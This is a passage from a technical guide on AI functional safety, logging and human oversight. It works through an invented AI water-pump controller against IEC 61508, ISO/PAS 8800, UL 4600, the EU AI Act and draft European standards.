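|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 million hours | 1 in 10 to 100 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1 million to 10 million hours | 1 in 100 to 1,000 |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10 million to 100 million hours | 1 in 1,000 to 10,000 |
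| SIL 4 | 1 in 100 million to 1 billion hours | 1 in 10,000 to 100,000 |

For hardware, engineers calculate the failure rate from data on how often relays and sensors break. Software does not wear out; it fails because of design mistakes, and does so whenever the same conditions recur. IEC 61508 therefore recommends software development techniques such as structured design, code analysis and tests that exercise every branch of the program, with stricter recommendations from SIL 1 to SIL 4. The assumption that a program developed this way is good enough for its band rests more on engineering judgement than on measurement. That assumption is at least plausible for programs that people can specify and read.

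The pump controller has no specification that states the right pressure for every combination of sensor readings, so the training data have to serve as one. The program may consist of a few hundred lines of arithmetic and several million learned numbers. Reviewing the code reveals almost nothing, and a single input can exercise nearly every line. The controller can also cause harm when every part works as built. If no summer in the training data was as hot as the present one, for example, it may choose a bad pressure.

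*The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), guidance from Britain's Institution of Engineering and Technology (IET), describes a gap between AI and conventional safety standards. Conventional safety arguments rely on proving that a system operates deterministically and safely across all its functions, and AI techniques differ greatly from those the standards recommend. The IET wants engineers to keep using IEC 61508 and close the gap with alternative safety arguments, but it concedes that no agreed norms of good practice for AI exist yet.

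### Thirty million hours without a failure

If the way the controller came about gives little assurance, its maker could try to measure how often it fails. Suppose the target is fewer than one dangerous failure in 10 million hours, the boundary between SIL 2 and SIL 3. Let λ be the true failure rate per hour and *T* the number of test hours. If failures occur at a constant rate, the probability of seeing none during the test is e^(−λ*T*). To claim the target with 95% confidence, the tester needs a result that a system exactly at the limit would produce by luck no more than 5% of the time:

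e^(−λ*T*) ≤ 0.05, so *T* ≥ ln 20 / λ ≈ 3.0 / 0.0000001 = 30 million hours.

That is about 3,400 years for one controller, or 360 million pressure decisions at one every five minutes. If one dangerous failure occurs in that time, the requirement rises to about 47 million hours. Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation did the same calculation for self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). A fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a fatality to show that the cars cause no more deaths per mile than American drivers do. That would take 100 cars driving day and night about 12.5 years.

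Operating hours from many copies can be added together only if the copies are identical. A provider that retrains its controller every three months gets about 2,200 hours from each copy of a version, so it would need to run that version in about 13,700 cities to reach 30 million hours. The count may have to restart with each new version, because retraining can change the controller's behaviour in situations it was not meant to affect. To argue that some of the old evidence still applies, the provider needs grounds for believing that the new version fails in the same ways as the old one and no more often.

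Simulation is faster. At a thousand times real time, it would take 30,000 computer-hours, or ten days on 125 computers. But a simulator can reveal only failures that its builders made possible. One that leaves out leaking pipes, for example, will never show groundwater getting into them. Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Embodied AI*, report that researchers still struggle to make models trained purely in simulation behave as intended in the physical world.

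The same arithmetic shows that the stop test in the water network proved little about reliability. If a device that has to work on demand passes *n* trials without a failure, we can be 95% confident that it fails less often than about 3 times in *n*. Thirty successful trials therefore establish only that the stop control fails less than about one time in ten, which is no better than the bottom of SIL 1. They are still a good check that the wiring is right.

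### A simple monitor around a learned controller

Engineers can avoid most of this burden by not relying on the learned controller for safety. A separate monitor, simple enough for people to specify and verify completely, checks what the controller does. If the controller's behavior leaves a safe range, the monitor switches to a simpler, well-understood controller. The computer scientist Lui Sha described this design, known as the Simplex architecture, in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001).

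In the water network, the monitor would read its own pressure sensors and switch the pumps to their local regulators if the pressure got too high. It has to act before the limit because the switch takes time. Suppose old mains are at risk above 7 bar, the pressure can rise by at most 0.1 bar per second, and detection and switching together take 12 seconds (illustrative figures). The monitor must then step in at

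7 − (0.1 × 12) = 5.8 bar.

The monitor might need only a page of logic, so engineers can check it line by line with the techniques that IEC 61508 recommends. They can also feasibly test it. Suppose the controller would send the pressure out of range once every two years. To keep dangerous failures below one in 10 million hours, or about one in 1,100 years, the monitor can miss at most about one in 570 of these events. That failure rate falls within SIL 2, and showing it at 95% confidence takes about 1,700 trials without a failure, which a test rig could run in a few days. The trials have to resemble real emergencies, so they can't just repeat one easy case.

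The provider still needs evidence for the figure of once every two years, but six years of operation without such an event would be enough, as would just over six weeks across 50 similar networks. But IEC 61508 does not let a designer claim fewer than one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours, about 11 years, for an ordinary control system unless that system itself meets the standard's requirements. When the provider retrains the controller, it has to establish the two-year figure again, but the evidence about the monitor remains valid.

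A gentler version of the design corrects the controller's commands instead of cutting it off. Perlo and colleagues mention control barrier functions among the tools for formally verifying robots. Let *h* be the distance to the limit, here 7 bar minus the current pressure. The barrier allows *h* to shrink only at a rate proportional to *h* itself:

d*h*/d*t* ≥ −*a* × *h*.

With *a* = 0.05 per second, the pressure may rise by at most 0.1 bar per second at 5 bar and 0.025 bar per second at 6.5 bar, so it can approach the limit but not cross it. This guarantee depends on an accurate model of how the pipes respond to the pumps, while the monitor at 5.8 bar can work with a much less accurate one.

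A monitor protects only against dangers that somebody has written into it. The controller could keep every pressure within range and still leave water standing in a side pipe until it goes bad. A sudden change of pump speed can also send a pressure wave through the mains and burst them before a monitor with a 12-second response can act, so the design needs a separate limit on how fast settings may change. If the monitor and the controller share a sensor and its reading freezes, both act on the same wrong value. The design also requires a safe state to fall back on, which the local regulators provide here. A car on a motorway has no equally simple safe state, and an AI system that ranks job applicants has no physical quantity to monitor.

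### How standards for learned components are developing

ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report on functional safety and AI, sorts cases by how much safety depends on the AI and how well existing methods can deal with it. The cases range from AI that makes decisions within a safety function to AI that engineers have separated so thoroughly that it cannot affect one. With its monitor in place, the pump controller probably belongs in between, because it is not part of the safety function but a bad version would trigger the monitor more often.

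The report separately classifies the technology by whether existing functional safety standards are enough for it, additional methods can make up the difference, or no adequate methods are known. A small decision tree that engineers can read may fall into the easiest class, while a large neural network will usually need at least additional methods. This classification helps a designer see early that a plan is unworkable, but nobody can claim conformity with the report because it is a technical report.

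The planned successor, the ISO/IEC TS 22440 series, is a technical specification and can contain requirements. Portail Qualité listed it as still under development in July 2026.

The car industry moved sooner with ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024. It builds on ISO 26262, which covers faults in a vehicle's electronics, and ISO 21448, which covers dangers that arise when nothing is faulty but the design is inadequate for the situation. A controller operating in its first extreme summer has the second kind of problem. Under ISO/PAS 8800, developers derive safety requirements for the AI component from those of the vehicle, manage the training data as part of the safety work, and assemble the evidence into an argument that the component is safe enough. ISO (2026) has listed a new project for a part on definitions and concepts.

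### Safety cases and UL 4600

A safety case is an assurance case for the safety of a whole system. It starts from a top claim, such as "the controller will not make the city's water unsafe to drink more than once in 1,100 years, under the demand and weather conditions listed". The writer divides this claim into smaller ones until evidence can support each of them. One might be that the monitor detects low pressure in time, supported by the 1,700 trials, and another that the local regulators keep the pressure safe, supported by their maintenance records. A third might be that the controller can contaminate the water only by lowering the pressure. A critical reader should challenge this claim, because the water standing in side pipes may be another source of contamination.

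UL 4600, which Underwriters Laboratories first published in 2020, is a standard for the safety cases of self-driving vehicles and other autonomous products. It lists the topics that a safety case has to address, including the conditions in which the product may operate, its training data, the people around it, and its maintenance. It does not prescribe a test or set an acceptable level of risk. Each topic comes with prompts, which range from mandatory to recommended, and with examples of common mistakes. An assessor can check the case against the list, which makes it harder to leave out an awkward subject.

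The standard also uses measurements called safety performance indicators to test whether claims in the safety case still hold once the system is in use. For the pumps, one indicator could be how often the monitor intervenes. The case is based on an assumed rate of one intervention every two years, so four in the first month would show that the assumption is wrong, even if nobody has been harmed. The provider would then have to find the cause and correct the system or the argument.

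In a safety case, as in any assurance case, the maker is arguing for its own product. The Nimrod, a British military aircraft, is an example of where that can lead. In 2006 one caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had prepared a safety case for the type only a few years earlier. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, found that the company had left about 40% of the hazards open and 30% unclassified. The people involved had assumed that the aircraft was safe because it had flown for 30 years, and treated the safety case as paperwork to confirm this.

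Defenders of safety cases reply that independent reviewers should challenge them, and UL 4600 requires an independent assessment. The Nimrod also had an independent adviser, the defence technology company QinetiQ, but Haddon-Cave found that it had failed to check BAE's work properly. Besides formal independence, a reviewer needs time, access to the test data and some way of stopping the product from going into service. The water utility could pay the reviewer itself and accept the controller only once the reviewer's written objections have been answered. A safety case at least gives the reviewer a specific argument to challenge, whereas a reviewer given only a folder of test reports has to guess what the maker thinks they prove.

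### The EU Code of Practice for general-purpose models

The methods so far assume that somebody knows what the system is for, but a general-purpose model, such as the large language model behind a chatbot, can write both poems and computer programs. The AI Act places additional duties on providers of the most capable of these models, which it describes as posing systemic risk. The Safety and Security chapter of the EU's voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out a way to meet these duties.

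A signatory first writes a Safety and Security Framework that describes how it will assess and control the risks. The framework must cover at least these four: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, loss of human control over the model, cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation of people. For each risk, the company normally defines tiers based on what the model can do. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be above what the model has already reached. To give an invented example for biological weapons, a lower tier might be that the model helps a novice reproduce a known pathogen, and a higher tier that it helps an expert design a new one.

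The company then evaluates the model, with independent outside evaluators unless an exception applies. It decides whether the risk is acceptable, allowing for a safety margin. If the risk is not acceptable, the company must add safeguards, or else restrict, withhold or withdraw the model. Possible safeguards include removing dangerous material from the training data, training the model to refuse certain requests, filtering its inputs and outputs, and giving access to a small group first. The company must also protect the model from theft.

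The chapter sets deadlines for review, which many engineering standards leave to the user. A signatory has to reassess its framework at least every 12 months, and sooner if it has reason to think the framework no longer works. It explains its decisions about a model in a Model Report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these providers. For its most capable models, it generally has to update that report at least every six months. The Act sets no such timetable for revising the Code itself, and only requires the AI Office to encourage revision as appropriate, particularly as standards emerge.

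The Code is still far less specific than an engineering standard. Like prEN 18228, it lets the company set the acceptable level of risk, but it also leaves most of the test methods open. Two companies can follow the Code with different risk tiers and different evaluations, so a buyer cannot compare their results. Even the chapter's requirement to allocate responsibility for risk within the company has needed a legal analysis and a checklist, which the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) provides.

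Failure rates would not help much here because attacks are deliberate, unlike a sensor freezing. A person who wants a weapon will try one request after another until something works and then share the method. Thousands of harmless conversations are therefore poor evidence of how the system will handle the next determined attacker.

The safety case is the engineering method most similar to the Code. In the Model Report, a provider has to argue from evidence that the risk is acceptable, and the AI Office and the outside evaluators can challenge that argument. Under the AI Act, providers may rely on the Code until there is a harmonised standard for these models. Portail Qualité's list of JTC 21's main projects in July 2026 contained no such standard.

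## Requiring accountability: logs, records and named responsibility

In engineering terms, an AI system is accountable if, after something goes wrong, someone can establish what happened, why, and who had to answer for it. In another invented example, 40 people in one district fall ill after a hot July evening, and the water utility suspects the pump controller. Investigators can use automatic logs to see what the pumps did. To find out why, they also need the version of the model that was running and the records of how engineers designed the system. They can't establish from data who had to answer for the outcome unless somebody assigned that duty beforehand.

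### What the AI Act requires

*Article 12* of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people recognise when a system may present a risk or has been substantially modified, and help the provider monitor it after sale and the deployer monitor it in use. A substantial modification is a change that the original assessment did not foresee and that affects the system's compliance with the Act or its intended purpose. These duties start on 2 December 2027 for uses on the Act's own list and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover.

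The article specifies what logs must contain only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Those logs must record the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input data that led to a match, and the identity of the people who verified the result. An auditor can check a log against that list, but for a pump controller the Act gives only the purposes of logging, so somebody has to work out which events serve them.

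Deployers must keep the logs for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless another law provides otherwise. The duty covers only logs "under their control", according to the wording reproduced by Mishcon de Reya. Article 19 puts a similar duty on providers. If the pump controller runs on the provider's servers, the utility may control none of the logs, and after an accident it would have to ask the provider for evidence against the provider. The utility can avoid this with a contract that requires the provider to send it a continuous copy of the logs.

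### How prEN 18229-1 selects events

The draft European standard on logging, CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework*, went out for public enquiry in May 2026 as prEN 18229-1. Older commentary can mislead because the January 2026 working draft also covered transparency and human oversight.

The draft defines an event as a change of state or circumstances, including an expected change that does not occur. If an alarm sounds in the control room and the operator does nothing, the inaction is also an event. Ordinary software logs tend to miss such events because they record only what the program did.

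In the draft's reading of Article 12, traceability means that an authority or the provider can reconstruct from the logs how the system was functioning, in enough detail to verify that it matched the version placed on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. Accountability requires more than this. For example, a log could confirm that the approved controller was running the approved pumps without showing why it kept the pressure so low.

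To decide how much traceability a system needs, the provider checks the characteristics of the hazardous situations in its risk analysis against a table in the draft. The first question in the table is whether the harm would be irreversible. If so, the provider has to plan to keep logs until the harm can be identified and attributed. Contaminated water can cause permanent kidney damage, and doctors and lawyers may need years to connect a patient's illness with water pumped on one evening. Keeping the pump controller's logs for six months would then be too short, even though it meets the Act's minimum.

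The provider can also use the frozen-sensor risk scenario to decide what to log, by asking what an investigator would need to see at each step. The log needs to record how long each reading has stayed the same, to show that the sensor was stuck, and the commands to the pumps, to show how the controller responded. It also needs a reading from a neighbouring sensor, to show the real drop in pressure, which the frozen sensor would miss, and a measurement of water quality, to show contamination.

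The first list of events to log will be incomplete. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), the draft of the international logging standard ISO/IEC 24970, acknowledges that developers cannot fully know what is important to log until the system is running. The European draft therefore has a clause on continually reassessing which events to log. Suppose a contractor leaves a valve half closed and the utility needs three days to find it because the log doesn't include valve positions. The provider should then add valve positions to the log.

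A more serious weakness is that the log depends on the risk analysis. If a provider never considered water standing in side pipes, it will have no safeguard against it and no record of it, and accidents often come from such oversights. The draft has a separate clause for other events that may help to analyse hazardous situations, which could cover some of these cases. A short compulsory list, like the one for biometric systems, would guarantee investigators a minimum record regardless of which risks the provider foresaw. For machines that control physical equipment, the list could consist of every command, the inputs behind it, the software version and any human intervention.

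Events that point to a possible substantial modification also have their own clause. In the water network, obvious candidates are the installation of a retrained model, the connection of a new district, and a run of commands outside the range the provider tested. The log can alert the person who has to decide whether any of these legally counts as a substantial modification.

### One pump command in the log

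The European draft refers to ISO/IEC 24970 in a way that turns some of its content into requirements. According to Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*, the international standard provides the technical specification and the European one connects it to the AI Act. ISO and CEN have had an agreement since 1991 to avoid duplicating work. By June 2026 the international text had reached its final draft, and the catalogue page for ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* lists it as in the last steps of production.

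ISO/IEC name the typical parts of a log entry as a time, a source, a code for the type of event, the data themselves and a label for severity. Entries can arise from normal operation, from automated monitoring or from human oversight. An entry for one command on the July evening could look like this (the format and all values are illustrative):

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Entry number | 4,118,207 |
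| Time of command | 2028-07-14T18:05:00.2+02:00 |
| Source | AI controller, station 17, pump 2 |
| Type and severity | Pump command; warning |
| Software and model | Controller 4.2; model of 30 June 2028 |
| Inputs | Sensor P17: 4.0 bar, unchanged for 55 minutes; forecast demand: 310 litres per second; complete inputs in file 88213 |
| Command | Keep set pressure at 3.4 bar |
| Result | Pump confirmed 3.4 bar at 18:05:01 |
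| Shown to operator | Yellow warning at 18:05:01: "P17 reading not changing" |
| Operator response | Operator 06 acknowledged warning at 18:06:40; no override by 18:10:00 |
| Hash of previous entry | 7be2… |

The operator's response comes after the command, so the controller can complete this entry only when the five-minute cycle ends. A crash before then would lose the whole entry. A more careful design writes the command immediately, then writes the response as a second entry with the same command number.

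With the model version and the complete inputs, investigators can rerun the decision. They can load the June model, feed it the stored inputs, and check that it gives the same command. Then they can replace the frozen reading with the pressure that a neighbouring sensor recorded. If the model now raises the pressure, the frozen sensor explains the decision. For a model that makes random choices, the log also has to contain the number that started the random generator, or the rerun may come out differently.

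In the ISO/IEC draft, log entries "should" have timestamps, but the accuracy of a timestamp "shall" suit the event. Accuracy to within a second is enough for an operator's response. A pressure wave travels through a water main at roughly a kilometre per second, so it reaches two stations two kilometres apart about two seconds apart. If the stations' clocks differ by three seconds, the log may show the wave reaching the farther station first, which could lead investigators to suspect the wrong pump.

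### Making tampering visible

A log is poor evidence if the company under suspicion could have rewritten it. The European draft has a clause on protecting logs, and ISO/IEC lists checking for tampering as one of the tasks of logging. A common technique is to chain the entries with hashes.

A hash function such as SHA-256 turns any text into a string of 256 bits. The same text always produces the same string, and changing a single character produces a completely different one. Nobody has published a practical way to find two texts with the same string. Let *e*ₙ be the text of entry number *n*, *H* the hash function, and ‖ the joining of two texts. The hash of each entry is then

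*h*ₙ = *H*(*h*ₙ₋₁ ‖ *e*ₙ).

Because each hash includes the one before it, changing entry 500 changes its hash and every later hash. Anyone who recalculates the chain will find that it stops matching at entry 500.

The chain alone does not stop the provider from altering its own log. The provider could change entry 500 and recalculate the hashes from there on, which takes an ordinary computer about a minute for a year of pump commands. It therefore has to give the newest hash to others at regular intervals, for example to the utility and the water regulator every hour. If the provider later rewrites an old entry, the recalculated chain will not match the hashes they hold. Only entries added since the last handover can still be changed without detection.

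Even then, the chain proves only that nobody has changed the entries since the handover. The entries may still be false, because the frozen reading of 4.0 bar goes into the chain in the same way as a correct one. The log may also be incomplete, since an event that the software never recorded leaves no gap. The pumps' electricity meters can help here, because they run separately and would show a pump speeding up without a command in the log. Finally, the chain cannot establish who was at the desk, because everyone on the night shift may use the same "operator 06" login.

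### Volume, cost and privacy

Sixty pumps that each receive a command every five minutes produce 17,280 log entries a day. At 2 kilobytes each, the entries take up about 13 gigabytes a year, which fits on a memory stick. But detecting a pressure wave may take 100 readings a second. At that rate, 200 sensors recording 8 bytes per reading would produce about 14 gigabytes a day, or 5 terabytes a year.

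The usual compromise is to keep the fast readings in a buffer that overwrites itself after, say, two days, and to save a portion permanently whenever something triggers it. The ISO/IEC draft allows for this kind of variation, and gives the example of logging more often during a cyberattack. Saving on a trigger works well for a burst main, which is obvious, but badly for contamination, because the first patients may see a doctor a week later, after the relevant readings have been overwritten. A utility can reduce the loss by also saving a few random minutes of readings every hour.

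ISO/IEC acknowledge that logging adds complexity and cost and can slow a system down. Their draft requires the provider to justify limits on memory, storage and processing power, and to specify what the system does in situations such as the log memory filling up. The pump controller could then carry on without a log, or hand control of the pumps to their local regulators. Handing over is better here because the network has a safe state. In a system without one, stopping because of a full disk might do more harm than a gap in the log.

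Reading logs takes more work than storing them. At five seconds per entry, one day's pump commands would take a person 24 hours to read. Software has to select the entries a person should read, so the rules for assigning severity labels deserve as much attention as the list of events to log.

Privacy is the strongest reason to log less. The sample entry shows how quickly operator 06 reacted to a warning, and a year of such entries would let managers rank the staff by speed. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, a deployer that uses a high-risk system in the workplace must inform the workers and their representatives. Logs can also expose residents' sensitive data. If the controller guarantees a minimum pressure at the homes of dialysis patients, an entry that contains such an address reveals a medical condition. Recording a code for the street's supply zone instead of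 the address would serve investigators almost as well.

According to VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), the international draft allows user identities in the log only where privacy permits, and recommends long-term storage only for logs with a legal or regulatory purpose. Outsiders get access only if they have permission and can guarantee confidentiality, secure storage and eventual deletion. The utility could record operators by number, keep the list of names separately, and open it only for an investigation under rules agreed with the staff.

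Deletion seems to clash with tamper-evidence, since removing an entry breaks the chain. The solution is to build the chain from the hash of each entry rather than its text:

*h*ₙ = *H*(*h*ₙ₋₁ ‖ *H*(*e*ₙ)).

The utility can then delete the text, keep *H*(*e*ₙ), and still verify the rest of the log. However, if the deleted text contained only the name of one of eight employees, anyone could hash all eight names and see which one matches. Adding a long random number to each entry and deleting it with the text prevents this.

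### Duties of management and staff under EN 18286

The July log entry includes an operator's name, but not the name of the engineer who decided that a frozen sensor should cause only a yellow warning, or of the manager who approved this. Automatic logs tend to collect evidence about the people nearest the accident. Cockburn (2026), in *Accountability Is A Design Property*, warns that a person "in the loop" can become liable by default without having the time, training or authority to change the outcome. Design decisions therefore also need records that name the people who made them.

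EN 18286, the published European standard on quality management, covers accountability within the provider's organisation. It supports Article 17 of the AI Act, which, as Smith explains in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, requires an accountability framework setting out the responsibilities of management and other staff. "Quality" here means compliance with the Act rather than customer satisfaction. Smith adds that a harmonised standard may not let the provider make arbitrary choices, such as picking controls from a list, as ISO/IEC 42001 allows.

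The enquiry draft of the standard, CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), has a chapter on management responsibility with clauses on quality policy and on roles, responsibilities and authorities. Other clauses cover staff competence, changes to AI systems, suppliers, serious incidents and failures to meet requirements. The draft defines top management as the people who direct the organisation at the highest level, and notes that they have the power to delegate authority and provide resources. This power matters because a safety manager without a budget can hardly be held accountable for much.

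At the pump company, a useful allocation of responsibility would state who approves a retrained model, who may block its release, who investigates an alarm from a customer, and who covers for each of them during holidays. An auditor could then ask for the June model's approval record, check the name and date, and interview the approver about the test results. If the approver cannot explain them, the company has assigned the responsibility only on paper.

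Assigning duties in a standard does not ensure that anyone carries them out. Two British standards, DCB0129 and DCB0160, divide responsibility for the safety of health software between its maker and the organisation that uses it. Cockburn cites research that found only 25.6% of the digital technologies used in National Health Service organisations were fully assured. The standards divided responsibility clearly enough, so a purchaser should ask for the finished safety documents before installation, as well as a statement of who is responsible.

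### Four responsibilities in the EU Code of Practice

The Code of Practice for general-purpose models, whose safety duties apply to the most capable ones, assigns responsibility in more detail. Under Measure 8.1 of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, *oversight* normally belongs to a committee of the board or another independent body, and *ownership* of a risk belongs to the executives whose work may create it, such as the head of research. These executives manage the risk and the response to serious incidents, and delegate parts of this work to the managers below them.

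A different executive, such as a chief risk officer, is responsible for *support and monitoring*, including risk assessments. This person must not also run research, product development or other core business that may produce the risk. The head of internal audit, or someone similar, provides *assurance* by reporting to the board or independent body on whether the whole arrangement is adequate, with help from outside auditors where appropriate. Small companies can use a simpler structure, in which one board member may hold the main responsibility for oversight.

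Banks have long used a similar separation, often called "three lines". Its main advantage is that the head of research, who wants to release the model, does not also judge the risk assessment. An auditor can check most of it from an organisation chart and the minutes of meetings. But Measure 8.1 does not give the risk officer a veto over a release, and a chart cannot show whether colleagues listen to the officer. Two further measures in the Code are meant to address this. One requires the company to give these roles enough people, money, information and computing power. The other requires a healthy risk culture. Possible signs of this include staff saying in anonymous surveys that they are comfortable raising concerns, and no retaliation against people who report risks to the authorities.

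The Code also requires the company to document any serious incident, including the harm and the victims, the chain of events, the model's part in it, the root cause, and related patterns such as near misses. A first report is normally due within two days if the model's involvement led to a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and within ten days for a death. The company must keep the documentation for at least five years. The Code's reason for keeping records before any incident occurs, given in a recital, is that nobody can reconstruct a chain of events in two days without the data.

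The Code does not bind the pump company, but the company could copy the separation cheaply. The head of engineering would own the risk, and a safety manager who reports directly to the managing director would monitor it.

### Several suppliers in one system

Assigning duties is harder when parts of the system come from different companies. Cockburn recommends a responsibility map that covers suppliers, deployers, integrators and operators and matches the technical reality of who can change what. For the water network, part of the map might look like this:

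| What can change | Who can change it | Record to keep |
|---|---|---|
| The AI model | Provider's training team | Version, training data, test results, approver |
| The demand forecast | Outside forecasting company | Version number with each forecast |
| The sensors' calibration | Maintenance contractor | Date, readings before and after, technician |
| The permitted pressure range | Utility's network engineer | Old and new values, reason, approver |
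| The warnings on the operator's screen | Provider, at the utility's request | Request, approval, date of change |

After the July illness, the provider could blame the contractor for the frozen sensor, the contractor could blame the provider for a controller that relied on the sensor's readings, and both could blame the operator. The map assigns much of this responsibility in advance. The contractor is responsible for the sensor, and the provider for how the controller treats a reading that never changes, because only the provider can change that. The yellow warning was a joint decision, so responsibility for it depends on the record of the request and the approval.

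The AI Act places the main burden on the provider of the complete system. Article 25 requires the provider and its component suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs, with an exception for most free and open-source tools. A deployer can also become the provider, for instance by selling the system under its own name. If a large cloud or model company refuses to negotiate with a small provider, the provider can fix the version of the component it uses, test each new version before accepting it, and make sure the pumps can run without the component. If it can do none of these, the provider is making the utility a promise about something it cannot control.

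Companies also have a motive not to keep logs that could incriminate them. Cockburn suggests that regulators presume against the operator or supplier when evidence is missing. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive has a similar rule for courts. If a defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence when ordered to, the court presumes that the product was defective unless the defendant proves otherwise. The directive covers software and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026.

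### AI agents and other companies' tools

An AI agent can choose mid-task which outside services to use, so a map drawn in advance may be incomplete. Suppose the utility buys a maintenance agent that plans repairs. The agent runs on another company's language model, books crews through a contractor's scheduling platform, and asks a third company's service to close valves. One night it closes the wrong valve, and 400 homes lose water. The valve company has a record of a valid request from the utility's account. The agent's provider can show that the agent sent it, and the model company has the model's input and output. Each company can say that its part worked as specified.

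*AI Agents Under EU Law* notes that the AI Act regulates the general-purpose model and the agent built on it separately, with different duties for the model's provider, the agent's provider and the deployer. It argues that the agent's provider should first make a complete inventory of the agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and affected people. It also discusses using controls outside the language model to keep the agent's permissions to a minimum. For example, the valve service could reject any request that would cut off more than 50 homes unless a named employee has approved it, and this limit would hold regardless of the agent's reasoning.

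Each request needs a reference number that every company copies into its own records, so that the separate logs can be connected. The agent should have its own login instead of using the utility's general account. That login could identify the agent, the task and the employee who authorised it, and expire when the task is finished. The valve service can return a receipt with a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The companies then cannot disagree later about what the agent asked for, though they may still disagree about why, and the agent's own explanation is weak evidence of its reasons.

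If an agent builds up a memory, the log has to preserve the memory and instructions it was using at the time, as well as the model version, or nobody can rerun the decision. The same version may behave differently in October than it did in tests in June, because it has stored notes from hundreds of repairs since then. *AI Agents Under EU Law* concludes that high-risk agents whose behaviour drifts untraceably cannot currently satisfy the AI Act. This fits the definition of traceability in prEN 18229-1, since nobody could verify that such an agent still matched the version placed on the market.

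By early 2026 the AI Office had published no guidance specifically on agents. The same paper cites a report in which The Future Society, a policy organisation, expected the coming standards to fall short on the risks from agents. A cautious utility could let its agent act only through services whose operators have agreed to keep matching logs and hand them over after an incident. For everything else, the agent would draft the request and an employee would send it.

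## Requiring human oversight: from reaction time to override

According to the log, on the July evening operator 06 acknowledged the warning about the frozen sensor and then left the pumps alone. Whether the operator could have kept the water clean depends on what the screen showed, what the controls could do and how many minutes were left. A requirement for human oversight has to address all three.

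### What Article 14 requires, and of whom

Article 14 of the AI Act, which AESIA (2025) reproduces in its guideline on human oversight, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The aim is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from reasonably foreseeable misuse. Oversight measures must match the system's risks, autonomy and context of use.

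The Act lists what overseers must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". They must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it well enough to notice when something goes wrong. They must also be able to interpret its output correctly and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output even when it is wrong. They must be free not to use the system in a particular situation, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. They must also be able to intervene in its operation or bring it to a halt in a safe state.

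Article 14 requires that people be able to intervene but does not oblige the operator to do so, so the remaining duties fall to the deployer. VDE's *Human oversight for high-risk AI systems* (2026) lists the deployer's duties under Article 26, which include appointing overseers with competence, training and authority, following the instructions for use, and suspending use if a risk or malfunction arises.

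The provider can build oversight measures into the system, where technically feasible, or identify measures for the deployer to carry out. For the pump controller, the low-pressure alarm and the stop control belong in the product, while only the utility can put a second operator on the night shift during a heatwave. A provider could abuse this division by leaving out the alarm and writing in the manual that the utility should watch the pressure at all times. The utility should therefore read the list of deployer measures before it signs, because it will be paying for them, and staffing one extra seat around the clock takes five or six employees.

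According to a law firm's summary on Mondaq, the Commission's draft guidelines treat human involvement as irrelevant to classification because it does not change what the system is for. Under that reading, a provider cannot avoid the high-risk category by pointing to an operator in the control room.

### Choosing a measure by the time available

The draft European standard on human oversight, prEN 18229-3, came out in Germany on 7 August 2026, and German readers could comment on it until 7 October. The draft costs about €105, but CEN-CENELEC's free table of contents shows that the provider identifies risk scenarios, sets a reaction timeframe, and then selects and documents measures. BSI's *BS EN 18229-3 AI trustworthiness framework* describes a scope that is not specific to any sector, so someone who knows the particular system has to work out the reaction time in seconds.

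The reaction timeframe is the time between the first sign of a problem and the harm it would cause. It largely determines which of the draft's three categories of measure will work.

*Retrospective review* means that a person examines what the system has already done. Water standing in a side pipe takes days to go bad, so an engineer who reads the flow records every morning is fast enough. Review also works where people can undo the damage. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) gives the example of a bank that discovers a fraud in time to reverse the payment. Review comes too late once someone has drunk contaminated water, because that cannot be undone.

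In *alert-triggered intervention*, equipment detects a sign of trouble and alerts a person, which suits a pressure drop that takes minutes to cause harm. In *continuous monitoring*, a person watches the whole time. This saves the seconds between an alarm and somebody noticing it, but people are bad at watching a screen where nothing happens, so it is best kept for short periods, such as the first hours after a retrained model goes live. The pump controller needs all three categories, each for different risks.

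Manheim and Homewood propose documenting each measure on a form that records its timing, the risks it addresses, the part people play, the conditions under which it works, the ways it can fail, and its review date. The conditions are the most useful entry. For the low-pressure alarm, they might read "operator at the desk, data link working, one alarm at a time". An assessor who reads that will want to know what happens when two alarms sound at once.

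### 330 seconds with one alarm, 480 with two

Suppose the water pressure in one district starts to fall, and groundwater will seep into the pipes 360 seconds after the first measurable sign of the drop. The operator can prevent this by opening a valve to the neighbouring district. The valve takes a minute to open, because opening it faster would send a pressure wave through the mains. All figures here are illustrative.

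| Step | One alarm (seconds) | Second alarm during diagnosis (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment confirms the fall and sounds the alarm | 30 | 30 |
| Operator notices | 60 | 60 |
| Operator works out what is wrong | 150 | 300 |
| Operator gives the command | 30 | 30 |
| Valve opens | 60 | 60 |
| **Total** | **330** | **480** |
| Margin before harm at 360 | 30 | −120 |

With one alarm, the operator succeeds with half a minute to spare. If a second alarm doubles the diagnosis time, the operator is still working out what is wrong when the groundwater comes in.

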